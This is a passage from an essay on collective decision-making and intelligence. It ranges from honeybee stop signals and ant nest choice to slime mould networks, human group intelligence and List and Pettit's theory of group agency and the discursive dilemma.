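The lead grows if the bracket containing *v* is positive, that is, when *x*<sub>u</sub> is greater than 1/*v*². Otherwise the lead shrinks and the swarm drifts back to a tie. So stop signals break a tie by refilling the pool of uncommitted scouts, not by weakening one side more than the other. Scouts for the site that is slightly ahead then recruit more of the uncommitted ones.

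With *v* = 2, a lead grows only if more than a quarter of the scouts are uncommitted. Without stop signals, the swarm settles into a tie with about 8 per cent uncommitted, too few for either site to pull ahead. At the tipping point, a quarter are uncommitted and three eighths support each site. Recruitment and abandonment then balance exactly. Discovery adds 2 × ¼ = ½ to each site per unit of time, so for the tie to hold steady, stop signals must remove the same amount:

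β × (⅜)² = ½.

This gives β ≈ 3.6. The same steps for any quality above 1 give the critical rate

β = 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)²,

which is only about 0.9 when *v* = 5.

Suppose a swarm's stop-signal rate is 2. If it finds two poor sites with *v* = 2, it stays tied between them, with nearly a fifth of its scouts uncommitted and free to keep searching. If it finds two good sites with *v* = 5, it soon settles on one of them at random. So the swarm waits when its options are poor, although no bee has worked out whether waiting is worthwhile. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stayed tied between two poor sites until scouts discovered a better third site, which it then chose.

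A real swarm can't wait indefinitely, because the bees live on the honey they took from the old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that scouts could gradually signal more often. In the example, raising the rate from 2 to 4 would break the tie between the poor sites. Gray and colleagues mention the same possibility, but neither paper reports bees doing this.

When one site is somewhat better than the other, a high rate of signalling can let the worse one win if it gains an early lead. Bidari and colleagues found a related problem in a foraging model, where strong stop-signalling could keep a colony at a feeder after another had become more profitable.

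The formula also applies to fewer cases than the story about waiting suggests. Reina and colleagues proved that with three equal sites and the same assumptions about quality, no amount of stop-signalling breaks the tie. In their revised model, scouts can break it by dancing and signalling often enough relative to how often they discover and abandon sites on their own, but the amount required rises steeply with the number of sites. The 1997 swarm reported 11 sites, though they were presumably not equally good. No one knows what kind of cavity would have a quality of 2, either. The model is most useful for showing that simple rules could make a swarm wait.

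It matters that scouts direct their stop signals at supporters of rival sites. Seeley et al. analysed a version of the model in which scouts signal to everyone they meet, and equal sites stayed tied whatever the signalling rate. Members of the larger group meet one another more often, so they receive more signals from their own side, which wipes out any lead.

### Choosing without comparing

A few well-travelled scouts might still compare the sites and sway the rest. The best evidence against this comes from rock ants, which live in small crevices and move when their nest breaks. A scout that accepts a new nest leads other ants there one at a time. Once enough ants have gathered inside, they begin to carry the rest of the colony, which is much quicker than leading them.

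*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) proposes that each ant scout has a fixed standard for nests. She enters a nest, forms a rough impression of it and accepts it if the impression exceeds her standard. If not, she forgets the nest and keeps searching. On this account an ant only accepts or rejects a nest, whereas a honeybee scout also adjusts her dance to how good the site is.

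In the team's simulations, ants accepted a good nest on 76 per cent of visits on average and a poor nest on 24 per cent. Suppose that 100 scouts set out and 50 find each nest first. On their first visits, 38 accept the good nest and 12 accept the poor one. If the other 50 then try the nest they haven't seen, with the same chances of accepting it, another 29 accept the good nest and 3 accept the poor one. The good nest now leads by 67 to 15, although no ant has compared the two and recruitment hasn't begun.

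To see whether real ants behave this way, Robinson and colleagues fitted 752 ants from six colonies with radio tags and offered each colony one good nest and two poor ones. An ant that remembered the good nest should have tended to return to it after seeing a poor one. Of the 20 ants that visited the good nest, then a poor one, and then another nest, 11 went back to the good nest and nine went on to the second poor one. This looks like chance, but 20 ants are too few to exclude a modest preference. Robinson and colleagues also accept that an ant might compare each new nest with earlier ones she remembers.

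In a later experiment, *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (Robinson, Feinerman and Franks, 2014), researchers prevented individual ants from comparing two nests. Automatic doors read each ant's tag and kept any ant that had entered one nest out of the other until the colony had begun to move. When the nests were far apart, all three colonies chose the good one, just as they did when ants could enter both. When the nests were close together, colonies tended to split between them in both conditions. The median time to a decision was 38 minutes with or without the restriction.

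Six colonies is a small sample for showing that comparison makes no difference to speed or accuracy. But even one colony that reliably chose well under these conditions would show that a colony can pick the better nest when none of its members can compare the two. The 2014 paper also describes an experiment in which removing the bees that had visited both nest boxes did not delay a swarm's decision, but the boxes were equally good, so comparing them would have helped little.

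Each ant judges the quality of a nest, so the ants are not simple switches. But no ant judges that one nest is better than another. That judgement exists only in the difference between the numbers of ants that gather at each nest.

### The swarm and the brain

Seeley et al. looked for cross-inhibition in swarms because models of the brain already contained it. One influential model, by Marius Usher and James McClelland, represents a choice, such as whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right, by assigning a group of neurons to each answer. Each group builds up activity as evidence for its answer arrives, loses some of it through leakage, and suppresses the other group. The first group to reach a threshold determines the answer. Scouts for a site act much like one group of neurons, with abandonment as the leak and the quorum as the threshold.

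The comparison led researchers to a signal in swarms that they might otherwise have missed. Iain Couzin, a biologist who was not involved in the research, says in Live Science's *Head Butts & Waggle Dances* that a process fundamental to human decision-making has turned out to be similarly important to bees.

Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, extended the comparison by testing whether the swarm model follows laws of human perception and reaction time. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can detect is a fixed fraction of what she is judging. If she can just tell 100 grams from 105, she will need a difference of about 50 grams at a kilogram. In simulations of two-site choices, the smallest difference in quality that the swarm could reliably detect also grew in proportion to the average quality of the sites. The simulated swarms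 also decided faster when the sites were better, consistent with Piéron's law that people react faster to stronger stimuli.

The fit with the Hick-Hyman law is looser. Under that law, reaction time is proportional to the information a person has to process. In the classic experiments, each extra option adds less delay than the one before, whereas in the simulated swarms each extra option multiplied the decision time. Reina and colleagues still count this as agreement because they let the amount of information grow exponentially with the number of options, as some studies of difficult tasks have done. If the relationship between information and options can be chosen that freely, many other curves would fit the law too.

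These results come from a model, and Reina and colleagues present them as a prediction to test on real colonies. They knew of one earlier test of Weber's law on a colony, and its findings did not fit the law. In *Not everything that counts can be counted* (2005), Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues offered rock ants nests with different numbers of entrances. The colonies could tell the nests apart, apparently by how much light came in, but Weber's law could not explain their errors.

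Reina and colleagues reply that rock ants often split between two nests and reunite later, so natural selection may have put less pressure on them to decide well the first time. That may be right, but only a test on bees can show whether the prediction holds for them. *Ratio-dependent quantity discrimination in quorum sensing ants* does report a pattern like Weber's law in a Japanese species, whose quorum thresholds varied more in larger colonies. But that finding concerns how well individual ants judge the number of nestmates present, not how a colony chooses between nests.

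Even if real swarms obeyed all three laws, that would not show that they perceive or think. Pais and colleagues note that their equations have the form of chemical kinetics, with scouts in place of molecules that react when they meet. They suggest that a single cell might choose which of several substances to feed on this way. The heater and the marble in syrup also shared an equation, which could not show whether either had a goal. Piéron's law is especially weak evidence, because it seems to hold for almost any system that accumulates evidence faster when the stimulus is stronger.

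The likeness between a swarm and a brain is more useful against the argument that a swarm cannot really decide because no bee in it makes the decision. When a person judges which way the dots are drifting, no neuron makes that decision either. If every decision required some part of the system to make it, people would not make decisions. One could answer that a person, unlike a swarm, is aware of the dots and of her answer. That difference might be important, but it has nothing to do with how the work is divided among the parts.

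### A goal fixed by evolution

A critic could accept that the swarm chooses a cavity but object that it chooses only the means to an inherited goal. Natural selection determined that swarms look for cavities and what makes a cavity good. Pais and colleagues suggest that evolution could also have tuned the rate of stop-signalling to the quality of the sites swarms usually find. If so, how long a swarm waits for a better site would also be inherited. The swarm would then resemble Ashby's homeostat, which searched for new connections but could not change the limits it had to keep within.

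Experiments on ants suggest that colonies' standards are less rigid than this. *Ants adjust attribute weights according to prior experience* describes colonies that judge nests by several features, including entrance size and interior brightness. Colonies relied more on a feature after experiencing surroundings where it was a better guide to the differences between nests. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* reports that rock ants can change their quorum when a move is urgent, and that they will leave a nest that has not deteriorated if they find a better one. *Exploration adjustment by ant colonies* reports that colonies already in good nests spend less effort exploring. Experience and circumstances therefore affect what a colony will accept and how much it explores, but all of these colonies still seek a good nest.

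The critic is right about that, but the girl whose father taught her to care about chess still wants to win. The need for a home is likewise the colony's own, because the colony will die if the search fails.

Evolution could not have supplied the swarm's goal of reaching a particular hollow oak two kilometres away, because nothing the bees inherited referred to that tree. The swarm sets this destination itself, to meet a need it did not choose. A few days after the scouts set out, thousands of bees that have never seen the oak warm up their muscles and fly to it.

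## What intelligence means when no one is in charge

A person would use some intelligence to pick the best of eleven tree cavities. Whether a swarm that does the same is intelligent depends on the definition, and three common ones lead to different answers.

The first comes from William James, who in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) compared Romeo with iron filings. If a card is between the filings and a magnet, the filings just press against the card. If a wall is between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. James took this ability to reach the same end by different means as the mark of a mind, and Michael Levin, among others, uses it to define intelligence. This ability closely resembles Ernest Nagel's plasticity, which the body's temperature control already has.

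The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π).

*V* is the reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and every extra bit halves the environment's weight. Suppose there are only three environments, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits and so weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛. A specialist that does perfectly in the third and earns nothing elsewhere scores ⅛. An all-rounder that earns half the reward everywhere scores 7/16. Nobody can calculate a real agent's score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. But breadth clearly matters under this definition, which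 includes no requirement for understanding.

On the third definition, intelligence means grasping reasons. A removal man who turns a sofa on its end because he sees it won't fit otherwise is intelligent in this sense. So is O'Brien's child, who leaves the apple because she thinks taking it would be wrong. Only this definition obviously requires a mind that understands.

It also matters whether we are calling an outcome, a procedure or a system intelligent. A walker lost in a hedge maze may get out by a lucky turn, which is only a good outcome. If she keeps one hand on the hedge, she is following an intelligent procedure, since it would get her out of many other mazes too. But if that hedge isn't connected to the outer one, she will circle it forever unless she notices that she has passed the same bench twice and tries something else. A system that can detect that its procedure is failing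 and change it is intelligent in a stronger sense than the procedure is.

### Ants that clear a path

Longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, work in groups to carry food too big for one ant. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, report that while some ants haul, others remove gravel from the ground between the load and the nest. Clearing helps because obstacles slow the load. A large piece of food took about 13 seconds to get through an empty corridor and about 182 seconds through one filled with beads, which the ants had to clear first. The ants also seem to clear more when the load requires it. They moved 259 beads in four trials with a large piece of food, but only 12 in six trials with crumbs, which an ant can carry alone.

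Scent marks prompt the ants to clear beads, though the ants look as if they foresee where the load will go. A nestmate had just left a mark near 97 per cent of the ants that removed a bead. Ants returning from a large piece of food leave such marks more often than ants returning from crumbs, which explains why crumbs prompt so little clearing. When the researchers put out oil from canned tuna, the ants marked the ground heavily and cleared beads, although there was nothing to haul.

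Fonio and colleagues conclude that no individual ant represents the goal and that goal-directedness emerges at the level of the group. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure because the group also cleared a path for the oil. The outcome is usually clever, but the group responds the same way to a load as to anything else that makes ants leave scent.

### The T-shaped load

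A group and its members usually face different problems, so it is hard to say which is more intelligent. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, avoided this by building the same puzzle in several sizes. The solvers had to move a T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow openings. Pushing the long end of the T through the opening is the obvious first move, but it is a mistake.

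Crazy ants tried the puzzle alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. They hauled the T because it smelled of food and their nest lay beyond the second opening. People tried it alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. Some human groups could talk freely. Others wore masks and sunglasses, were forbidden to speak or gesture, and could influence one another only by pulling on the load's handles, much as ants do.

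According to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, whereas small groups did so about half the time and large groups always did, given enough tries. People working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts about 60 per cent of the time. Groups of people who could talk did so about 75 per cent of the time, and silent groups only about 17 per cent. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, a talking group did about as well as its average member and worse than its best.

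Success rates alone can make groups look cleverer than they are. Suppose one ant in ten could solve the puzzle. If seven ants tried it separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent, and with 80 ants success would be almost certain. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* describes a check for this, in which researchers compared real groups of these small monkeys with "virtual groups" made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups did better.

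For the ants, the better evidence is how the load moved. Small groups moved it randomly and got stuck in dead ends. Large groups moved it smoothly until they hit a wall, then slid along the wall to an opening. They also occasionally left the wall and hit it somewhere else, which kept them from going in circles.

Dreyer's team reproduced this in a simulation with simple rules. An ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. After that, she tends to pull whichever way the load is already moving, and this tendency is stronger in larger groups. One newcomer among 80 can hardly turn the load, so the load keeps its direction. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term memory that exists only in the group.

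The load keeps its direction because the ants respond to how it is moving, whereas a heavy trolley keeps rolling the way someone pushed it through momentum alone, which nobody calls memory. The way the ants pull now therefore carries information about where the load was heading a moment ago. "Memory" seems a fair word for this, as it did for the chemical tags on a bacterium's receptors, though it holds only a direction.

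The silent human groups followed a similar rule with worse results. Meters on the handles showed that the first few people to pull set the direction, roughly by majority, and the others followed. The groups usually chose the most obvious move, which was wrong. The researchers suggest that people gave up their own view for the one they expected others to hold. Conformity, which gave the ants a procedure that none of them had alone, made people abandon a better one. The groups that talked discussed a move for tens of seconds before making it, which gave less obvious ideas a chance.

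On average, people solved the puzzle better than ants, and only the best ant groups outdid the worst human solvers, yet Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) announced that ants had beaten people. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told the magazine that a single person finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does. The article also described the ants as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner", a phrase that appears in the Weizmann Institute's press release *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). The phrase is misleading because, to succeed, the ants did not need to calculate how the T would fit through the openings.

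### More than one maze

Solving a single puzzle is weak evidence of intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020) tested the same species more widely by scattering cubes at random over a board and letting ants haul a ring across it. Single ants could pass through gaps too small for the ring, so an ant's own route was often useless for moving it. Groups still solved some mazes in which the cubes closed off 55 per cent of the board to the ring. At about 60 per cent, most mazes have no solution.

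The ants did much better than a simulated ring that rolled towards the nest with some random jostling. When the load was trapped, ants that were not carrying it explored up to about 10 centimetres around it, then took hold and steered it towards ways out. The ants were far less efficient when traps were much deeper than that. The group can therefore handle many unfamiliar mazes, but it is always doing the same kind of task, and it depends on individuals that have found a way round.

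Larger groups are not always better. Popular Science's *Crazy Ants Cooperate To Carry Food* reports that when researchers supplied an unusually large object, so many ants were following the general direction that they couldn't get round obstacles. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025) describes a robot that applied a tiny force to loads of different sizes. Groups of two to four ants moved their load erratically, large groups moved in an orderly way, and medium-sized groups responded most to the robot. The persistence that helped with the T can therefore become a handicap when the group needs to respond to a slight cue.

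### Decoys and difficult choices

Economists call a chooser irrational if adding a bad option changes her preference between two better ones. Suppose ants can move into a dark nest with a wide entrance or a bright nest with a narrow one. A third nest, which also has a narrow entrance but is even brighter, is a decoy. It is worse than the second nest and may make the second look good by comparison. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt gave 26 ant colonies a choice of this kind, and the decoys made no difference.

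Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, then tested individual ants as well. After visiting a decoy, single ants switched their preference between the other two nests, but whole colonies did not, probably because most ants in a colony know of only one site and have nothing to compare it with. This is a good outcome but weak evidence of intelligence, since a device that compares nothing, such as a smoke alarm, can't be misled by a decoy either.

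The same ignorance can also lead colonies to choose badly. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann, 2013), ants chose between a dark nest and one lighter by varying amounts. Colonies did better than single ants when the nests were nearly alike, but worse when the difference was obvious. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, reports that single ants got the easiest choices right 90 per cent of the time and colonies 80 per cent. Recruitment helps with hard choices, but it can also commit a colony to a bad nest that many ants happen to find first, whereas a lone ant visits both nests and sees the difference.

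Colonies seem better than single ants at handling many options. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, describe an earlier experiment in which single ants chose much less well between four good and four poor nests than between one of each, while colonies did equally well in both cases. In their own experiment, single ants took longer to decide when there were two nests than when there was one, but colonies took less time.

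That is what we would expect if a colony's choice is a race between nests to gain enough support. Suppose each of two nests takes either 60 or 120 minutes, with equal chances. If only one is available, the colony takes 90 minutes on average. If both are available, it takes 120 minutes only when both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 75. A lone ant that compares the nests needs extra time to do so.

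The result also qualifies the idea that an ant only accepts or rejects each nest and then forgets it. An ant without memory should have decided faster with two nests, because she would have had more chances to accept one. These ants were slower, which suggests they remembered what they had seen. But they belonged to a different species from the rock ants in Robinson's experiments, and ants rarely choose a home alone in nature.

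Colonies can behave irrationally. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, used a model to show that the best strength of positive feedback depends on the number of options. A group tuned for two options can therefore change its preference when a third appears. Whether a colony looks rational thus depends partly on the options the experimenter offers.

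### A single cell in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is one enormous cell with millions of nuclei and no brain. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes the experiment that made it famous. Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues spread the mould through a maze with food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, leaving a single tube along the shortest path. The researchers saw this as "a primitive intelligence".

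The mould settles on the shorter route without comparing any lengths. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker, and the rest waste away. Suppose two tubes join the same pieces of food and one is twice as long. If they start with the same capacity, the shorter one carries twice the flow. If capacity then adjusts to match flow, that ratio doubles with each adjustment, reaching 64 after five. This is a good procedure, and engineers have borrowed it. But the mould started out in every corridor of the maze, so it never had to find its way through.

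In some other mazes the mould did have to travel, but the food's chemicals spread along the corridors, and it simply followed the rising concentration. Reid notes that no one had given a mould the same maze twice to see whether it learned.

*Rules for biologically inspired adaptive network design* (Tero and colleagues, 2010) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers placed food at the positions of stations on a map of the Tokyo area. In about a day, the mould built networks comparable to the railway in total length, efficiency and resistance to breaks. Dębińska (2026), in *Model organism as boundary object*, argues that such comparisons rest on analogy, metaphor and equivocation. The mould's tubes and the railway's tracks count as the same kind of thing only after someone has reduced both to points and lines. The comparison is still informative about networks, but it doesn't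 show that the mould solved the railway planners' problem, which included mountains, money and passengers.

The better argument for the mould's intelligence is the range of its behaviour. It balances protein and carbohydrate in its diet, and it avoids its own slime trail, so it doesn't search the same ground twice. *Decision-making without a brain* adds that it trades speed against accuracy in difficult choices and makes some of the same irrational choices as people and starlings. On Legg and Hutter's definition, that variety counts for more than the Tokyo network does. Since the mould makes such errors and ant colonies avoid them when presented with decoys, neither behaviour is a reliable sign of a mind.

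### Whether human groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for whatever causes this pattern. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in groups' scores, and a group's score on that factor predicted how well it later played draughts against a computer.

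This "collective intelligence factor" was only weakly related to how intelligent the members were. It was higher in groups whose members read other people's feelings well and took more equal turns speaking. A 2021 meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, covering 22 studies and 1,356 groups, again found a general factor. How members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

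Not everyone accepts this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta concluded that "smart groups are simply groups of smart people" (quoted in O'Bryan, Beier and Salas, 2020, *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*). In their studies, individual intelligence explained about four fifths of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and argued that a few groups that made little effort on any task could produce much of the pattern. The meta-analysis has far more data than any single study, but Woolley's own team helped to write it. Researchers still disagree about the source of the factor.

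Even a solid factor would only rank groups against one another. The top group could still do worse than its best member working alone, so O'Bryan and colleagues prefer to define collective intelligence as an improvement over individuals. The factor also can't show that intelligence exists without understanding, because everyone in these groups understood the tasks.

### Circling ants and copied guesses

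Army ants are nearly blind and navigate by following the scent of the ants in front. If a group loses the main column, its trail can close into a loop. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a loop in Guyana about 1,200 feet around. The ants kept circling for two days, and many of them died. Each ant was following a rule that normally takes her where she needs to go, but nothing in the column detected that it had passed the same place before.

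People who reason well can end up in a similar position. Suppose two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour, either red or blue, and the rest are the other. People take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which colour they think is in the majority. If the first two both say "red", a third person who draws blue should still say "red", because two draws outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after her. The first two balls drawn are both the minority colour with probability ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, and then a hundred sensible people can all give the wrong answer. If they had pooled their draws, they would almost certainly have been right.

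Intelligent people make mistakes too, so a system's mistakes don't prove that it lacks intelligence. The test is whether it can detect that its procedure is failing and change it. Hauling ants do this to a small extent when ants from outside steer a trapped load. But in the passages Giancotti quotes, Dreyer's team assume that the ants apply the same rules whatever the shape of the obstacle.

In *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto (2021) give a reason to look beyond behaviour. Biologists often say animals have personalities if they differ from one another in consistent ways. By that test, Ashby's homeostats have personalities too, because each settles at its own pace. Japyassú and colleagues think a single ant trail is too simple to have a personality, but a colony may be a candidate if its competing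 recruitment groups regulate one another, as honeybee scouts do with their stop signals.

The same argument applies to intelligence. A colony that lowers its standards in an emergency, or gives more weight to a feature that has proved useful, is adjusting its own procedure. House-hunting colonies are therefore better candidates for intelligence than a team of ants moving a T-shaped load, even though the team's performance is more striking. On the third definition, neither qualifies, because there is no evidence that any colony understands why one nest is better than another.

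Agency seems to need much less than this. The bacteria that swam towards a sugar they couldn't use were hardly clever, yet bacteria are the standard example of minimal agents. A clever result may also not need an agent at all. At a livestock fair in 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox and found that the middle one was within 1 per cent of the true weight. Each visitor wanted to win a prize, and Galton put the guesses in order, but the crowd itself wasn't trying to find out anything.

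## Human organisations as agents

The visitors who guessed the weight of the ox shared no aim, but a meat company that buys cattle seems to have one. Its buyers send in estimates, its managers compare prices at several markets, and the company makes an offer. Unlike ants, the people involved understand the process. It is less clear whether the company is an agent in addition to them.

The best-known argument that companies can be agents is in *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They start with agents in general and then ask which groups qualify. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has beliefs, which are states that represent how things are; it has desires, which are states that encode how it would like things to be; and it can act on its surroundings to get what it wants in light of its beliefs. The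 definition is functional, meaning that a state counts as a belief because of what it does in the system. The buyers' estimates are among the company's beliefs if its offer falls when the estimates fall, and profit is among its desires if it stops buying animals that lose money.

A thermostat can meet these conditions too. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts this but thinks there is little point in calling it an agent, because a simple mechanical explanation is enough. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, also requires an agent to keep pursuing its goal in widely varying circumstances. He excludes a sunflower that turns with the sun but includes a robot that finds bottles lying on a table and stands them up, whatever their size and position.

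Pettit uses this requirement to distinguish group agents from people who merely act together. Suppose strangers on a beach see a child in trouble and form a chain into the water to reach her. They have a plan but no settled way of making plans as a group, so nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a raft on the beach, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff. A lifeboat charity, by contrast, has crews, a budget and a committee that decides where to put the next boat, so one can roughly predict how it would respond to a kind of flood it has never dealt with.

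### An argument from the social sciences

If a company meets a definition of agency, that might only show that it is convenient to talk about it as an agent. List argues that some companies really are agents.

1. Social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of certain organisations without treating them as agents.
2. If scientists cannot explain a thing's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we have good reason to believe it has that property, unless other considerations outweigh this.
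3. So we have good reason, with the same proviso, to believe that those organisations are agents.

List's earlier version adds a step between the premises, based on W. V. Quine's idea that a theory is committed to whatever must exist for it to be true. If the best theory of markets describes firms as agents, it is committed to group agents, and anyone who accepts the theory should accept that group agents exist unless they have a reason not to.

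The second premise fits List's comparison with forces in physics, but scientists also rely on simplifications they know to be false. Astronomers, for example, often treat planets as points when calculating orbits. They could include the planets' width and still explain the orbits, however, so this simplification is not indispensable. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise.

Economists describe firms as maximising expected profit, and theorists of the Cold War described the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The profit-maximising description can predict a firm's behaviour well even if the firm has no such goal. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that competition drives out firms that lose money, so the survivors may look like skilful profit-seekers even if they succeeded by luck.

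Describing an organisation as a single agent sometimes predicts its behaviour badly. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis first as choices by two governments, and then through the routines and officials inside them. The Soviet Union had shipped its missiles to Cuba in secret, yet the crews who built the launch sites did not camouflage them. This makes little sense as a single agent's choice, but it is understandable if the crews were building the sites as they always had at home. One might still need to treat the Soviet Union as an agent to explain why it wanted missiles in Cuba at all. List's argument therefore seems strongest where the parts of an organisation reliably carry out one policy, and "indispensable" may be too strong for some textbook cases.

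### Three judges and a contract

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that attributing beliefs to a group was only an indirect way of attributing them to its members. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, replies that even if every member of Cuba's governing party intended to have coffee tomorrow, it would not follow that Cuba intended to have coffee. Agreement among members is therefore not enough to give a group an attitude, and a puzzle about courts suggests that it isn't necessary either.

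Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay damages. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a contract and he breached it.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court followed the majority on every question, it would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this kind of case in the 1980s. Pettit extended the problem to any group that has to settle connected questions and called it the discursive dilemma. To keep its own views consistent, such a group may have to reject its members' majority view on some questions.

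In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. For a group of two or more people whose questions are connected like those in the table, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions. It must work whatever consistent views the members hold (universality), give all members equal weight (anonymity), and settle every proposition by the same rule, based only on the votes on that proposition (systematicity). The group's resulting views must also be consistent and complete, where completeness means that the group accepts each proposition or its denial.

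The three judges' votes are enough to prove it for a court of three. Each of these statements has exactly two supporters: "there was a contract" (A and B), "there was a breach" (A and C) and "the defendant is not liable" (B and C). Under anonymity, it doesn't matter which judges support a statement, so systematicity requires the rule to treat all three alike. If the rule accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the court to say that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction.

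A group that wants consistent views must therefore give something up. It could leave some questions unanswered, as a hung jury does, or let one person decide. As O'Madagain explains, dropping systematicity looks more attractive, because members keep their equal votes and the group still answers every question.

The premise-based procedure does this by having the judges vote only on the contract and the breach. The court derives its verdict from those votes and finds the defendant liable, although only judge A thinks he is. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, contrasts this with letting members discuss the premises but vote on the conclusion, which here would clear the defendant. A court that has to publish its reasons cannot easily clear him, since each premise needed to find him liable has majority support among the judges.

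In List's version of the case, the court reaches a verdict that none of its three judges agrees with. The defendant is liable only if he did a certain thing, a contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three think he is not liable. But the court votes on each premise separately, and each passes by two votes to one, so it finds him liable.

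The order of the questions can also matter. If the original court votes first on the contract and then on liability, it finds that there was a contract but no liability, which commits it to denying the breach even though two judges believe there was one. Whoever sets the order can influence what the court believes. O'Madagain observes that a group could adopt a principle for ordering its questions, but it would have to argue for that principle from premises, which would need an order too. He does not think this makes groups worse reasoners than individuals, who don't choose the order in which they become convinced of things and also eventually run out of reasons.

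Members can manipulate the premise-based procedure in another way. Suppose judge B cares more about clearing the defendant than about answering honestly. He believes there was a contract, but if he votes that there wasn't, only judge A supports the claim that there was, and the defendant wins. Explaining that verdict requires knowing what B wanted. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) challenges List and Pettit's claim that such groups form and act on attitudes in ways nobody can explain at the level of their members. B's vote supports the challenge, at least regarding how a court reaches its view. Once the court has a view, though, the bailiffs act on it whatever the judges privately think.

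### What the members have to intend

Pettit accepts that colonies of ants and bees, whose members behave more or less mechanically, act for goals much as a single animal does. No bee needs an intention about the swarm's choice, but Pettit argues that people can form a group agent only by going along with it intentionally, because they are answerable for what they contribute to the group.

A packer who only wants her wages can belong to a group agent if she knows that her work contributes to what the company does. Pettit compares this to a mountaineer who knows that climbing endangers her health and regrets the danger, but climbs anyway. The mountaineer endangers her health intentionally in a weak sense, because she does so knowingly, and the packer contributes intentionally in the same sense. The packer's membership need not be voluntary either, since she may have taken the job to avoid starving.

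The members also need a way to establish what the group wants and believes, so that they can act on it. In the simplest arrangement, which Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, they authorise one person to speak for the group and follow what that person says. The spokesperson gives the group its attitudes by stating them, rather than reporting attitudes it already had. Few groups are dictatorships, so members usually decide the group's attitudes together, using votes, committees and some means of correcting contradictions.

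A group with such a voice can make commitments. If someone reports that she intends to repay a loan and then doesn't, she can say that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. Pettit argues that a company cannot use the first excuse, because its official statement creates the intention and so cannot misreport it. If it also wants to be trusted, it can pledge not to use the second. This seems right about contracts, but it is harder to accept when a company announces that safety comes first while its managers reward crews for leaving on time. The members have accepted the announcement as the company's voice, but they are following the rewards, which are better evidence of what the company wants.

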